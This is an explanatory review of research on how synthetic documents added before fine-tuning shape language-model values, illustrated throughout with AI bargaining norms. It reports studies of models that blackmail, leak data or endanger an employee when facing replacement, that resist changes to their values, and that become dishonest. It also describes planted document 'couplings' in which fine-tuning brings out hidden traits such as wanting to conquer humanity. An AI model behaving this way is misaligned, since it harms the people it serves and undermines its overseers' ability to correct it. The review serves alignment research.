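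Google suggests that documents carry fewer of these accidental habits than example conversations, because documents don't show the model the format of an answer. But documents can still carry some. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes machine-written questions and answers, added to pretraining, in which answers about a person's age repeatedly included the dates of birth and death. This could lead a model to give a lifespan when someone asks for an age.

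Google also found a recurring story in its documents, in which a character criticises Gemini for some action and then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. The team thought this sent the model a confused message, and told the writing model to avoid it. The team also banned text that read like corporate propaganda.

### Finding the patterns before training

Reading documents one at a time won't reveal a pattern that is a problem only because it is so common. Google therefore built a three-step check:

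1. A language model reads several batches of examples and lists the recurring features of each batch.
2. The team merges duplicates and keeps only features that appear in more than one scan.
3. For each remaining feature, a language model counts how often it appears in a larger sample, using both a loose and a strict definition.

In this check, the team found that too many of the example conversations began by validating the user's emotions. It suspected that these openings made the model more likely to agree with a deluded client, so it removed those conversations and retrained the model. The share of responses that began this way fell from 26% to 20%, but the model agreed with delusions about as often as before. In a second test, the team removed conversations that began by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user, and the share of such openings fell from 52% to 41%.

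So the most obvious explanation was apparently wrong, and removing the examples only partly removed the habit. The tests of delusion also did not detect the change in the model's style. Similarly, training on negotiation documents might make a model open every negotiation with an apology without changing its average split.

Murray and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from an unwanted behaviour. One of their tools searches for prompts that trigger it, and another looks for the training examples that may have caused it. They found, for example, that Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with computer code. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses were in a single set of coding problems.

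Some side effects are hard to predict even for people who can read the training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine learning researchers to predict which behaviour a set of training examples would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a frontier language model was right 86% of the time on the same sets. The team had searched for datasets with hard-to-predict effects, so ordinary data should be easier. But they also cite a case involving a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. Data meant to teach it business skills made it more dishonest, which Anthropic discovered only after release. Negotiation documents would be close to business skills in subject, so a developer should test for dishonesty as well as for changes in the split.

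### Why the results differed

The two trials tested different things, so their results don't conflict. OpenAI tested whether documents alone would change a model that was then post-trained on unrelated problems. Google trained its model on documents and then on conversations that demonstrated the same traits, and the conversations also worked without the documents.

The companies also trained their models differently after the documents. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on unrelated problems, while Google's training, as the team describes it, ended with fine-tuning. Google's results therefore don't show that the traits would survive the kind of training OpenAI used. They may still be a good guide to Gemini. In an earlier post, Google DeepMind found that finished Gemini models behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests to versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.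 The team warns that this may not be true of other companies' models.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken the effect of documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) cut a Claude model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AI. In a related experiment, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

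The documents also differed. OpenAI used an existing set about AI systems in general, which Tice and colleagues had written for a narrower experiment. Google wrote about Gemini by name, planned how each document would show a trait and why, and revised its documents repeatedly after failures. It used the auditing test to guide those revisions, so its results on that test may look somewhat better than they should. OpenAI might have found a larger effect if it had revised its documents as much. The two companies did not run a common test, so it is impossible to say how much each difference mattered.

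A developer who adds example negotiations to documents about bargaining should also train a version of the model on the examples alone. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether the documents contributed anything.

### Documents in which the AI always compromises

A developer who wants a model to compromise more might write thousands of case studies about AI negotiators. In every one, the two sides start far apart, the AI makes a concession, and they reach a deal. Each story is sensible, but together they resemble Google's examples about asking for clarification, and the model could learn to concede in any disagreement.

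In the earlier example, A and B can divide 100, and A gets 20 without a deal. If A opens by asking for 60 and has learned to meet the other side halfway, it settles for 45 when B offers 30, but for 30 when B offers nothing. B gains 15 just by starting with a more extreme position. If A has also learned that every negotiation ends in agreement, it might accept a final offer of 15, although it would get 20 by walking away.

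*PieArena* (2026), which tests models in realistic negotiations, found that they occasionally accept deals that are worse than no deal, perhaps because they put too much weight on reaching agreement. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a model without negotiation training was dividing items with another player. Hats and balls were worth 5 each to the model, and books were worth nothing. When the other player resisted, the model agreed to take only a book. Pretraining on documents full of happy compromises could make such models accept bad deals more often.

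The habit of compromising could also spread beyond negotiation. If a supplier agrees to a price of $500 and then sends an invoice for $700, a purchasing agent should insist on $500. An agent that had learned to compromise everywhere might offer $600.

To prevent this, the documents need to include negotiations in which the AI is right to refuse, and disputes in which there is nothing to negotiate. Google got its best results with a description of the traits that also explained how to weigh them against each other and when not to follow them. A description for bargaining could say that the AI should reconsider its demand when the other side gives a good reason, but should never accept less than it would get without a deal.

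If the AI in the documents refuses only when the other side is rude, the model may learn to refuse rude people instead of bad offers. Writing matched versions of each document would help, much as Kumar and colleagues wrote four versions of each of theirs. In one version, A could have an outside option worth 20 and reject a final offer of 15. In an otherwise identical version, A would have no outside option and accept the offer.

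Google's check would work well on documents like these, because many of the important features are easy to count. Before training, a developer could calculate how often the two sides reach a deal, the split is exactly halfway between the opening demands, the AI concedes first, and the AI is the buyer. If the AI concedes first in 95% of the documents, the developer can rewrite some of them before the model learns to concede first.

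## Documents that decide what later fine-tuning teaches

A set of fine-tuning examples usually fits more than one rule. If an assistant splits 100 equally in every example, it could be following a principle of equality or just trying to reach a deal as quickly as possible. A model trained on these examples could follow either rule in a new situation where the two lead to different behavior. Documents can influence which rule the model learns, even if they change little on their own.

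*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a training method, which Google DeepMind later adapted for Gemini 3 Flash. The developer writes a specification of how the model should behave and why. A language model then writes many documents that discuss the specification, and the target model trains on those documents before it trains on examples of the behaviour.

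### Two values from the same cheese preferences

Li and colleagues first demonstrated the method with cheese. In their fine-tuning examples, an assistant stated preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things or American things, or for no deeper reason. The team wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by American culture. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

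The copies ended up with different values on subjects unrelated to cheese. The affordability copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the America copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, with mixed results. They wanted to know whether the documents really changed what the cheese examples taught, or simply changed the model's values directly. For each model and value, they compared four copies and calculated

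(both − examples only) − (documents only − neither).

If the documents make pro-American answers 20 points more common both with and without the cheese examples, the result is zero, because the examples added nothing. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama's result was about 16 points for America but nothing for affordability. In three of the six models, the America documents produced more pro-American answers without the cheese examples than with them.

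The team didn't have all of the original data and trained each copy only once, so this isn't an exact replication. It does suggest that documents are more reliable at changing a model's values directly than at changing what it learns from examples. To show the second effect in bargaining, an experimenter needs all four copies.

### Fairness or profit

In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used documents to choose whether the model would favor fairness or profit. The model plays a clerk who assigns trading runs to ship crews. An invented charter, loosely based on egalitarian principles, gives each run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year and has further rules for ties. The profit rule gives each run to the cheapest crew.

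The team trained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, each on 190 million tokens of documents. One copy's documents were about clerks who follow the charter, and the other's were about clerks who maximise profit. The team then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two rules always led to the same choice of crew.

When the rules disagreed, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time, although the charter's crew cost about one and a half times as much on average. The profit copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So documents can determine whether a model puts fairness or profit first, at least when the examples are perfectly neutral. (Changing 2% of the examples was enough to override this, as described earlier.)

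This worked better than the cheese experiment, perhaps because the documents described the same job that the examples taught. The cheese models had to apply a value they had learned about food to politics. But the clerk never had to bargain, because no crew could refuse its decision or make a counteroffer.

### From simple conversations to an email agent

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model managing a company's email learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking company data or endangering an employee. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were single questions with good answers, and looked nothing like the email task.

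| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: harmful actions | Qwen3-32B: harmful actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is a version of deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes a model on answers in which it reasons about its specification before responding. Training on documents and then on examples without reasoning also beat this baseline on both models.

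This result has held up better than the cheese result. When Baines and colleagues tested the models Li's team had released, they measured 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3, and a Qwen2.5 model they trained themselves scored 6%. But both Qwen models had already been through post-training when they saw the documents, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect would survive a company's full post-training.

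The documents also reduced the number of examples the models needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Without the documents, Qwen2.5 needed 40 times as many examples to do about as well. Qwen3 needed 60 times as many when the examples had no written reasoning and 10 times as many when they did. These figures don't count the text in the documents, so the reduction in total training text is smaller.

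The advantage also shrank as the number of examples grew. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions whether or not it had seen the documents. The test may have become too easy to show a remaining difference. If not, the documents may be most useful to a developer who has few good examples and add little for one who has a great many.

### Rules and reasons

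A specification for bargaining could just list rules, or it could also explain why they make sense. Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. The first only stated the rules, and the second added the reasons and values behind them. The third was as long as the second, but it broke each rule into many narrower ones instead of explaining it. All three used the same amount of training text.

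Both longer versions reduced harmful actions more than the bare rules did. The two differed most clearly in how often the models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with narrower rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

A negotiating agent could misuse a rule in the same way. If its only instruction is to reach fair terms, it might invent a rival offer to push a stubborn counterpart into accepting an equal split, and consider this fair. A narrower rule could forbid invented offers but leave out invented deadlines. Both would be covered by an explanation that deals depend on each side being able to believe what the other says.

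Fine-tuning examples can also include the reasons for the behaviour they show. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant passed up a chance to do something unethical. This lowered its rate of unethical behaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

In a negotiation transcript, the assistant could similarly say that an equal split makes sense because neither side has another offer. But this would reveal that the assistant has no alternative, which a real negotiator might prefer to hide. Documents can explain the deal without the assistant having to explain it in the transcript.

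### Three lessons from the same 50/50 deals

Nobody appears to have tried the cheese experiment with bargaining. The following version is an illustration, not a result.

Suppose a developer has thousands of transcripts in which two parties divide 100. Neither party gets anything without a deal. The other side offers half, and the assistant accepts. Before fine-tuning on these transcripts, the developer trains three copies of a base model on different documents:

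- The equality documents explain that both sides should receive the same amount, whatever alternatives they have.
- The outside-option documents explain that both sides should gain the same amount compared with having no deal. In the transcripts this means 50 each, because both sides would otherwise get nothing.
- The speed documents explain that haggling wastes time, so a sensible negotiator takes the first offer that is better than no deal.

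Every transcript fits all three explanations. They come apart when the model plays A, who gets 20 without a deal, against B, who gets 0. If each copy fully learns the lesson in its documents, it should respond to B's first offer as follows:

| Documents | B offers A 15 | B offers A 30 | B offers A 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equality | Refuses, asks for 50 | Refuses, asks for 50 | Accepts |
| Outside options | Refuses, asks for 60 | Refuses, asks for 60 | Refuses, asks for 60 |
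| Speed | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |

The outside-option copy proposes 60 for A because A and B then each gain 40 over their outside options, which is also the Nash solution. The speed copy has no preferred split, so B could get it to accept 21.

An experimenter would need more than one of these offers to tell the lessons apart. The equality and speed copies both accept an offer of 50. An offer of 30 separates those two, but the equality and outside-option copies both refuse it and differ only in their counteroffers. Switching roles also helps, because when A offers B 40, a copy playing B should refuse if it learned equality and accept if it learned either of the other lessons.

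The illustration also shows how two developers could use identical transcripts of successful deals and still build incompatible agents. If A's developer used the outside-option documents and B's used the equality documents, A would demand 60 and B would demand 50, as in the clash described earlier.

Without any documents, what the model learns from the transcripts would probably depend on its existing habits. A model that already gives away half in almost every dictator game seems likely to learn equality. The documents might not be enough to overcome that tendency.

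A simpler solution in this case would be to add transcripts in which the assistant has an outside option of 20, the other side has none, and the assistant turns down an offer of 50 before settling on 60. An assistant that had learned either the equality lesson or the speed lesson would have accepted the 50, so these transcripts would rule out both. Documents are more useful for situations that the developer can't foresee or demonstrate, such as one where A isn't sure what its outside option is worth.

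### When fine-tuning brings out something else

Documents can also make fine-tuning teach something nobody intended. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) call two behaviours coupled if training a model to show one also leads it to show the other. They deliberately created such couplings with documents about invented characters.

For each character, the team generated 1,000 documents describing two behaviours, mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary web text, and trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on the mixture. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behaviour. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and persuades people to give up their human friends. Ducky's fine-tuning examples showed only the duck-style explanations.

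After training on the documents alone, neither model showed the second behaviour in any of the 100 responses the team checked per character. Fine-tuning alone didn't produce it either. But when fine-tuning followed the documents, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and character. For example, models trained on the documents and then fine-tuned only to talk about science like a rubber duck encouraged users to let their friendships go.

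A developer who tested the model between the two stages would have found nothing wrong. Standard tests of ability wouldn't have raised suspicion either, because Qwen's scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by at most about 2 points.

The effect was selective. When Hahm and colleagues trained the Ducky version of Qwen to explain science like Mickey Mouse instead, it discouraged friendships in only 4% of responses, and it never did so when trained to explain science like a classroom teacher. Across all three characters, training on a substitute behaviour produced the second behaviour at most 10% of the time, compared with 49% to 93% for training on the behaviour in the documents. Models may have learned this selectivity directly from some of the documents. The instructions for one character, who loves owls and acacia trees, included the claim that anyone who prefers another animal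 also prefers another tree. But Ducky's instructions did not include a claim like this, so it can't fully explain the selectivity.

Couplings can also form chains. The team added a second set of 1,000 documents for each character. These documents linked the second behaviour to a third without mentioning the first. The team then fine-tuned Qwen on the first behaviour only.

| Fine-tuned behaviour | Linked behaviour | Third behaviour | How often the third appeared |
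| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | Names Gumi, a Korean city, as its favourite | 100% |
| Is interested in quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | Wants a vast structure built around the star Polaris | 71% |
| Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages human friendships | Recommends whisky as a present for classmates | 64% |

No document described the first and third behaviours together, so someone searching the training data for the source of the whisky recommendations would find nothing about rubber ducks next to them.

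Couplings between traits don't always work in both directions. Training Qwen to prefer acacia trees made it prefer owls 100% of the time, but training it to discourage friendships never produced the duck style. The friendship examples used an ordinary voice, which may have taught the model not to use that style.

These couplings are strong, but they were produced in fairly small models by documents about little else. Hahm and colleagues didn't test whether they also form in a realistic pretraining mixture. Developers sometimes want similar couplings. Kutasov and colleagues expected that if documents gave Claude a detailed picture of its intended character, fine-tuning on some of its traits would bring out the rest. The same mechanism can spread good or bad traits, depending on which traits the documents link.

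### Concession and flattery

Suppose a developer writes documents in which successful AI negotiators praise the other side, thank them for their patience, and make an early concession. The developer might want only the concessions and include the praise to make the stories more natural. A customer later fine-tunes the model on friendly support conversations to give it a warmer tone. If the model has learned from the documents to associate praise with concessions, it could start giving refunds it would previously have refused, even though none of the support conversations concerned money.

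The two behaviours may already be connected. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) had agents play a buyer who demands a full refund from a seller. Buyers prompted to be agreeable gave up more than 40% of the refund, while those prompted to be disagreeable gave up less than 10%. Some of this gap follows from the usual definition of agreeableness, which includes a willingness to compromise. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that training on human ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers, may be one reason language models concede too early.

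A formula from evolutionary biology shows how such a connection could stay hidden. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply it to reinforcement learning. Let *s* be the amount of some trait in a response, such as 1 if the model concedes too early and 0 if it doesn't. Let *ω* be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that response. The average amount of the trait then changes by

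Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

the covariance between the two. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in the responses that training makes more likely, even if the reward ignores it. The team tested this on a small Qwen model that earned rewards for correct arithmetic while users suggested answers. The formula closely tracked changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model, although the reward depended only on correctness.

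Suppose half of a model's replies are flattering, and it concedes too early in 30% of replies whether they are flattering or not. Documents then change this to 50% of flattering replies and 10% of the others. The overall rate is still 30%, so a developer who checks only that number sees no effect. Later training makes 90% of replies flattering without changing how often the model concedes within each group. The overall rate rises to

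0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%.

In the formula, *ω* is 1.8 for flattering replies and 0.2 for the others, and the covariance is 0.16, which is the 16-point rise. The formula doesn't fully explain Hahm's results, because training can't amplify a behaviour that never occurs. But models already concede too early some of the time, so a coupling wouldn't have to create that behaviour.

Written descriptions of traits are a poor guide to which traits will change together in training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time, chosen from 49 in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and measured the effect on 66 values. They then tried to predict these effects from how similar the values were. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the effects, while similarity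 between the models' internal activations when they applied the values had a correlation of 0.45. So even if flattery and concession sound like different traits, a developer can't assume that training one will leave the other unchanged.

### Finding and breaking a coupling

Hahm and colleagues used unlearning to remove a coupling they had planted. They built a set of 1,000 questions and answers showing the unwanted behaviour and trained the model to make those answers less likely. Later fine-tuning still produced the intended behaviour in 98% to 100% of responses, and the unwanted behaviour never appeared. They knew what to remove because they had planted it, but a developer who doesn't suspect a link between flattery and concession wouldn't know to build such a set.

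Unlearning would also be harder to apply to concessions because, unlike discouraging friendships, which is always unwanted, conceding is sometimes the right choice. The unlearning set would have to contain only concessions that the model made for no good reason, or the developer might produce a model that never concedes.

An alternative is to confine an unwanted behaviour to a specially labelled context, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their experiment on learned neologisms. They trained their 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about that context, then fine-tuned it on risky advice, some of it in German or in Shakespearean prose, with the label attached. Without the label, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't seen the documents, and it still picked up the writing styles. So documents can separate behaviours that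 appear together in the fine-tuning data. But telling the model during fine-tuning that it was supposed to give harmful advice worked better and took much less compute. A company whose sales records mix a pleasant tone with needless discounts could try something similar, by labelling those conversations as examples of a seller giving in too easily.

The coupling is probably easier to avoid when writing the documents. A developer could vary tone and concessions independently, so that flattering negotiators hold firm as often as blunt ones do. Because couplings can form chains, the developer should check the whole collection, not just each document. If one set of documents links flattery with apologising and another links apologising with concession, fine-tuning for flattery could still make the model concede.

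Developers can look for remaining couplings with prompts, which take less compute than fine-tuning. When Hahm and colleagues told their document-trained models to show the first behaviour, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of responses on average, without any fine-tuning. The same prompts never produced it in models that hadn't seen the documents. A developer could tell a negotiating model to be warm and complimentary, without telling it how to bargain, then have B offer it 15 when it would get 20 without a deal and see whether it accepts.

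## How little later training can undo the documents

Developers usually keep training a model after adding documents. A company might fine-tune it on general instructions and then on its own sales records, and either step could remove a bargaining norm that the documents taught. Two experiments measured this kind of loss. In one, documents made a model show more concern for animals, but training on a few thousand unrelated examples removed most of its lead over a model trained on questions and answers. In the other, a model learned a fairness rule from 190 million tokens of documents but stopped following it after fine-tuning that included 164 contrary examples.

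### Concern for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose to study animal welfare partly because post-training rarely addresses it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see. Post-training may also rarely address how to divide a surplus. Ordinary instruction data probably contains few negotiations, so training on it would do little to change a norm the model already has.

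One copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open assistant, was trained on about 2,700 synthetic documents, such as policy memos, research abstracts and news reports. The documents described institutions that got better results by considering animal welfare, and claimed that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings, but they never told the reader to care about animals. Another copy was trained on a similar number of exchanges in which a user asked about an animal and the assistant replied compassionately.

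The test had 26 questions, most of which didn't mention animal welfare. In one, a farmer with 1,200 acres of corn asks how to schedule spraying against aphids. In another, a city wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park. A language model graded each answer on whichever of 13 criteria applied, such as whether the answer considered the animals' interests and offered less harmful alternatives. Refusing to discuss the subject earned a low score.

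Brazilek and Tidmarsh then fine-tuned both copies on general instructions that had nothing to do with animals.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The first 2,500 examples lowered the document-trained copy's score by 29 points, although none of them contained arguments against caring about animals. The next 2,500 raised both copies' scores, and the gap closed because the other copy gained more. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect this happened because their own questions and answers were structured differently from the general instructions.

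The last row compares two ways of teaching compassion, and both copies could still have been more compassionate than an untreated model, so it doesn't show that the documents' effect had disappeared. A second comparison suggests that the documents still mattered. The control was a copy trained on documents about urban density that were produced in the same way. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the copy trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%.

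In their summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe values taught through documents as "substantially more durable" than those taught by instruction tuning. Their figures don't support this well. The documents had a much larger effect to begin with, but the document-trained copy then lost more than a third of its score, while the copy trained on questions and answers never lost any.

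### What could explain the difference

The document-trained copy learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, while the other copy learned from only 0.19 million because it trained on the assistant's short answers and not on the questions. The initial lead of 36 points could come from this 27-fold difference as much as from the form of the text.

Both the document training and the later fine-tuning used adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. Values learned this way might be easier or harder to remove than values learned during full pretraining. The model was also small, and it was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial model sees in post-training.

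The grading may also be biased, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, and could have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested three models as document writers, training on Gemini's documents gave a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's and 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. They attribute this to differences in what the three models were optimised for, but a grader biased towards its own style would produce the same pattern. They haven't checked the grader's scores against human ratings.

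The result seems to conflict with that of Tice and colleagues, whose aligned documents still had a large effect after post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters, because they added documents to a finished assistant, while Tice and colleagues added them before post-training. Order can't be the whole explanation, because when Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from the base model in another experiment, ordinary supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced the compassion scores, although reinforcement learning that rewarded generally helpful answers did not. The amount of text may matter more, since Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many synthetic tokens.

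The documents were only about animals, but the model also became more compassionate towards people, and that difference survived some later instruction tuning. The model also seemed to defer less to users, and it became more reluctant to accept changes to its values, even in a trade that would have made it more compassionate. A developer who teaches a bargaining norm through documents should therefore check whether the agent still follows its owner's instructions about price.

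### The dispatcher's two rules

Baines and colleagues avoided several of these problems in their experiment with a clerk who assigns trading runs to ship crews. They trained all of the model's weights on the documents, tested models of several sizes, and included a control trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary text. Their later training was also directly about the clerk's job, so it could contradict the documents.

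They trained each model in three stages:

1. The base model trained on documents about AI clerks who follow either the charter or the profit rule, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The 190 million tokens in the largest matched comparison were about 47,000 documents, each used four times.
2. The model trained on 100 million tokens of general conversations, which turned it into an assistant.
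3. The model trained on 8,192 examples in which a clerk assigns crews without explaining why.

A model that knew neither rule chose the titles, audiences and topics for both sets of documents. The writing model then produced one version of each document for the charter and one for the profit rule. The instructions for each set never asked for documents that mentioned the other rule in order to reject it.

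One example from the third stage shows how both rules can lead to the same choice. The run needs three sailors for five days and a crew with a skill of at least 4. Each crew quotes a starting fee, a daily rate per sailor and a supplement for specialist work. For Kest, these are 40, 20 and 65 coins, so its total is 40 + (20 × 3 × 5) + 65 = 405 coins.

| Crew | Skill | Total quote | Qualifies under the charter |
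| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kest | 5 | 405 | Yes |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 | No |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 | No |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 | No |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 | No |

Kest is both the cheapest crew and the only qualified one, so a model can learn to choose Kest without learning which rule the clerk is following. Suppose instead that Uvara had a skill of 4, enough to qualify, and had done six runs this year while Kest had done seven. The charter would give the run to Uvara because it has done fewer, but the profit rule would still give it to Kest. The test consisted of conflicts like this one.

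### What 164 contrary examples did

In one version of the third stage, Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, so that the two rules disagreed and the clerk chose the cheapest crew. In another version, the clerk followed the charter in those examples. The table gives the share of test decisions in which GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the charter.

| Examples in the third stage | Charter documents | No dispatch documents | Profit documents |
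| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rules always agree | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% favour profit | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 2% favour the charter | 92% | 77% | 38% |

With charter documents, the contrary examples cut charter-following from 90% to 13%, only 8 points above the control trained on the same examples. The contrary examples totaled about 180,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth as many as the documents. In those examples, the model trained only on the clerk's answers, about 2% of the text, so a few thousand tokens were enough to teach it to choose the cheapest crew.

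The reverse case was less one-sided. After profit documents and 2% charter examples, the model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%, and followed the charter 38% of the time. The control followed the charter 77% of the time after the same examples, so the profit documents did weaken their effect. But no other model clearly showed this, and Baines and colleagues trained each version only once, so it is too early to conclude that a profit motive is harder to remove than a fairness norm.

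A small share of examples can have such a large effect because the rest don't favor either rule. When both rules choose Kest, they predict the clerk's answer equally well, so only the 164 conflicts distinguish them. On each conflict, a model that gives the cheapest crew a probability of 7% has a penalty of −ln 0.07, or about 2.7, compared with about 0.08 for a model that gives it 92%. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by switching the model to the profit rule, without making its predictions worse on the other 98% of examples.

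Sales records could have the same effect on a bargaining norm. Suppose A has learned from documents to propose 60/40 when it has an outside option worth 20 and B has none. The company then fine-tunes A on thousands of deals, nearly all at 60/40, except for 2% in which B was desperate and A took 80. The 60/40 deals fit both "give each side an equal gain" and "take as much as the other side will accept", because most partners may have refused to go below 40. Only the deals at 80 distinguish the two rules, and they favour the second.

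Adding an equal number of examples that favour the charter may not offset those that favour profit. When Baines and colleagues made 10% of the examples favour each, most of the documents' benefit disappeared. A company whose staff bargain fairly only some of the time could therefore erase the norm without intending to favour either style.

Larger models learned more from the documents, but that didn't protect the norm. A Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, trained on 50 million tokens of charter documents, followed the charter 65% of the time. That fell to 9% when 2% of the later training examples were profit examples. A 27-billion-parameter version trained on 190 million tokens fell from 75% to 5%. The documents had no visible effect on the smallest model, which had 4 billion parameters. Adding more documents also helped little. Going from 190 million to a billion tokens for GLM-4.5-Air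 left charter-following at 89% with neutral examples and 17% with profit examples.

The same sensitivity lets developers use a small number of examples instead of documents. Without any dispatch documents, 164 charter examples raised GLM-4.5-Air's charter-following from 37% to 77%. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, they raised it from 43% to 85%, a larger increase than the documents produced on their own. If a developer can write clear demonstrations of the split it wants, a few hundred may be enough to produce most of the desired change.

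### A case where the documents held up better

Contrary examples did less damage to the safety training that Li and colleagues developed for an email agent. Baines and colleagues rebuilt that experiment and replaced some of the good fine-tuning answers with bad ones. With no bad answers, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 6% of the time after training on both the documents and the examples, and 44% after training on the examples alone. When 2% of the answers were bad, the rates rose to 31% and 65%.

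Both versions got worse by a similar amount, so the document-trained version kept most of its advantage. But when 20% of the answers were bad, the document-trained model took harmful actions 67% of the time, as often as the original model did without any of this training. Qwen3 got worse more gradually and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the answers were bad.

The two experiments may have had different results because their contrary examples were not equally similar to their tests. The bad answers were replies to single questions, but the test put the model in charge of a company's email, whereas the dispatcher's contrary examples were the same task as its test. If so, a bargaining norm taught through documents would survive some selfish advice in ordinary chat data better than a few hundred selfish negotiations.

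### The price of keeping a norm

Following the charter costs money. In a further test, Baines and colleagues varied how much by changing the quote from the crew that the charter favoured, and they measured how often the model still chose that crew. The test assumes that a model will pay extra to follow a norm, but only up to some price.

A single compliance rate does not show that point. The team found that smaller price differences gave the profit rule too little influence, so it set its quotes to make the control choose between the two rules about evenly. The 90% rate therefore applies to a particular range of prices. A model might follow the charter almost every time when that costs 5% more and almost never when it costs three times as much.

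An experimenter could also measure how strongly a model holds a bargaining norm by how much it will give up to keep it. If A proposes 60/40 when B would have accepted 30, A gives up 10. If B would have accepted 5, A gives up 35. The experimenter could tell A the lowest offer B will accept, lower that figure step by step, and record when A stops proposing 60/40. If a model keeps to the split when doing so gives up 10, but takes 95 when B would accept 5, the most it will give up for the norm is between 10 and 35.

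Varying the smallest share B will accept would also be a more sensitive way to measure what later training removes. After fine-tuning on sales records, the model might still settle at 60/40 when pushing for more would gain it little, but abandon that split for a smaller gain than before. A test in which B always holds out for nearly 40 would miss this change.

The test doesn't show whose money the model should spend. The clerk spends its operator's coins on the charter, just as a negotiating agent would spend its owner's money on fairness. A developer would have to decide what price is acceptable before treating a higher price as an improvement.

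### Rules that the examples left out

The charter has seven rules that can decide between crews. All seven appeared in the documents, but only five decided any examples in the third stage. The other two were a limit of three runs per crew per week and a tie-break in favour of crews that had deferred more often that quarter. A developer would face a similar situation with bargaining, because no set of example negotiations can cover every case in which a norm applies.

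Baines and colleagues found that a model learned a rule reliably only if it had seen the rule demonstrated, either in the documents or in the examples. About half of their documents contained a worked case. In one memo, four crews are tied on runs this year and on days since their last run, so the clerk gives the run to the crew with four deferrals. The other documents described the rules and their purpose without following a case through to a decision.

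When the team replaced all the worked cases with descriptions, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's charter-following fell from 65% to 37%. The control scored 22%, so descriptions alone produced about a third of the effect. The profit documents worked almost as well without worked cases, perhaps because "choose the cheapest" is much simpler than a list of qualifications and tie-breaks. Dividing a surplus by outside options is closer in complexity to the charter, so documents about it should probably include the numbers and work through to the final split.

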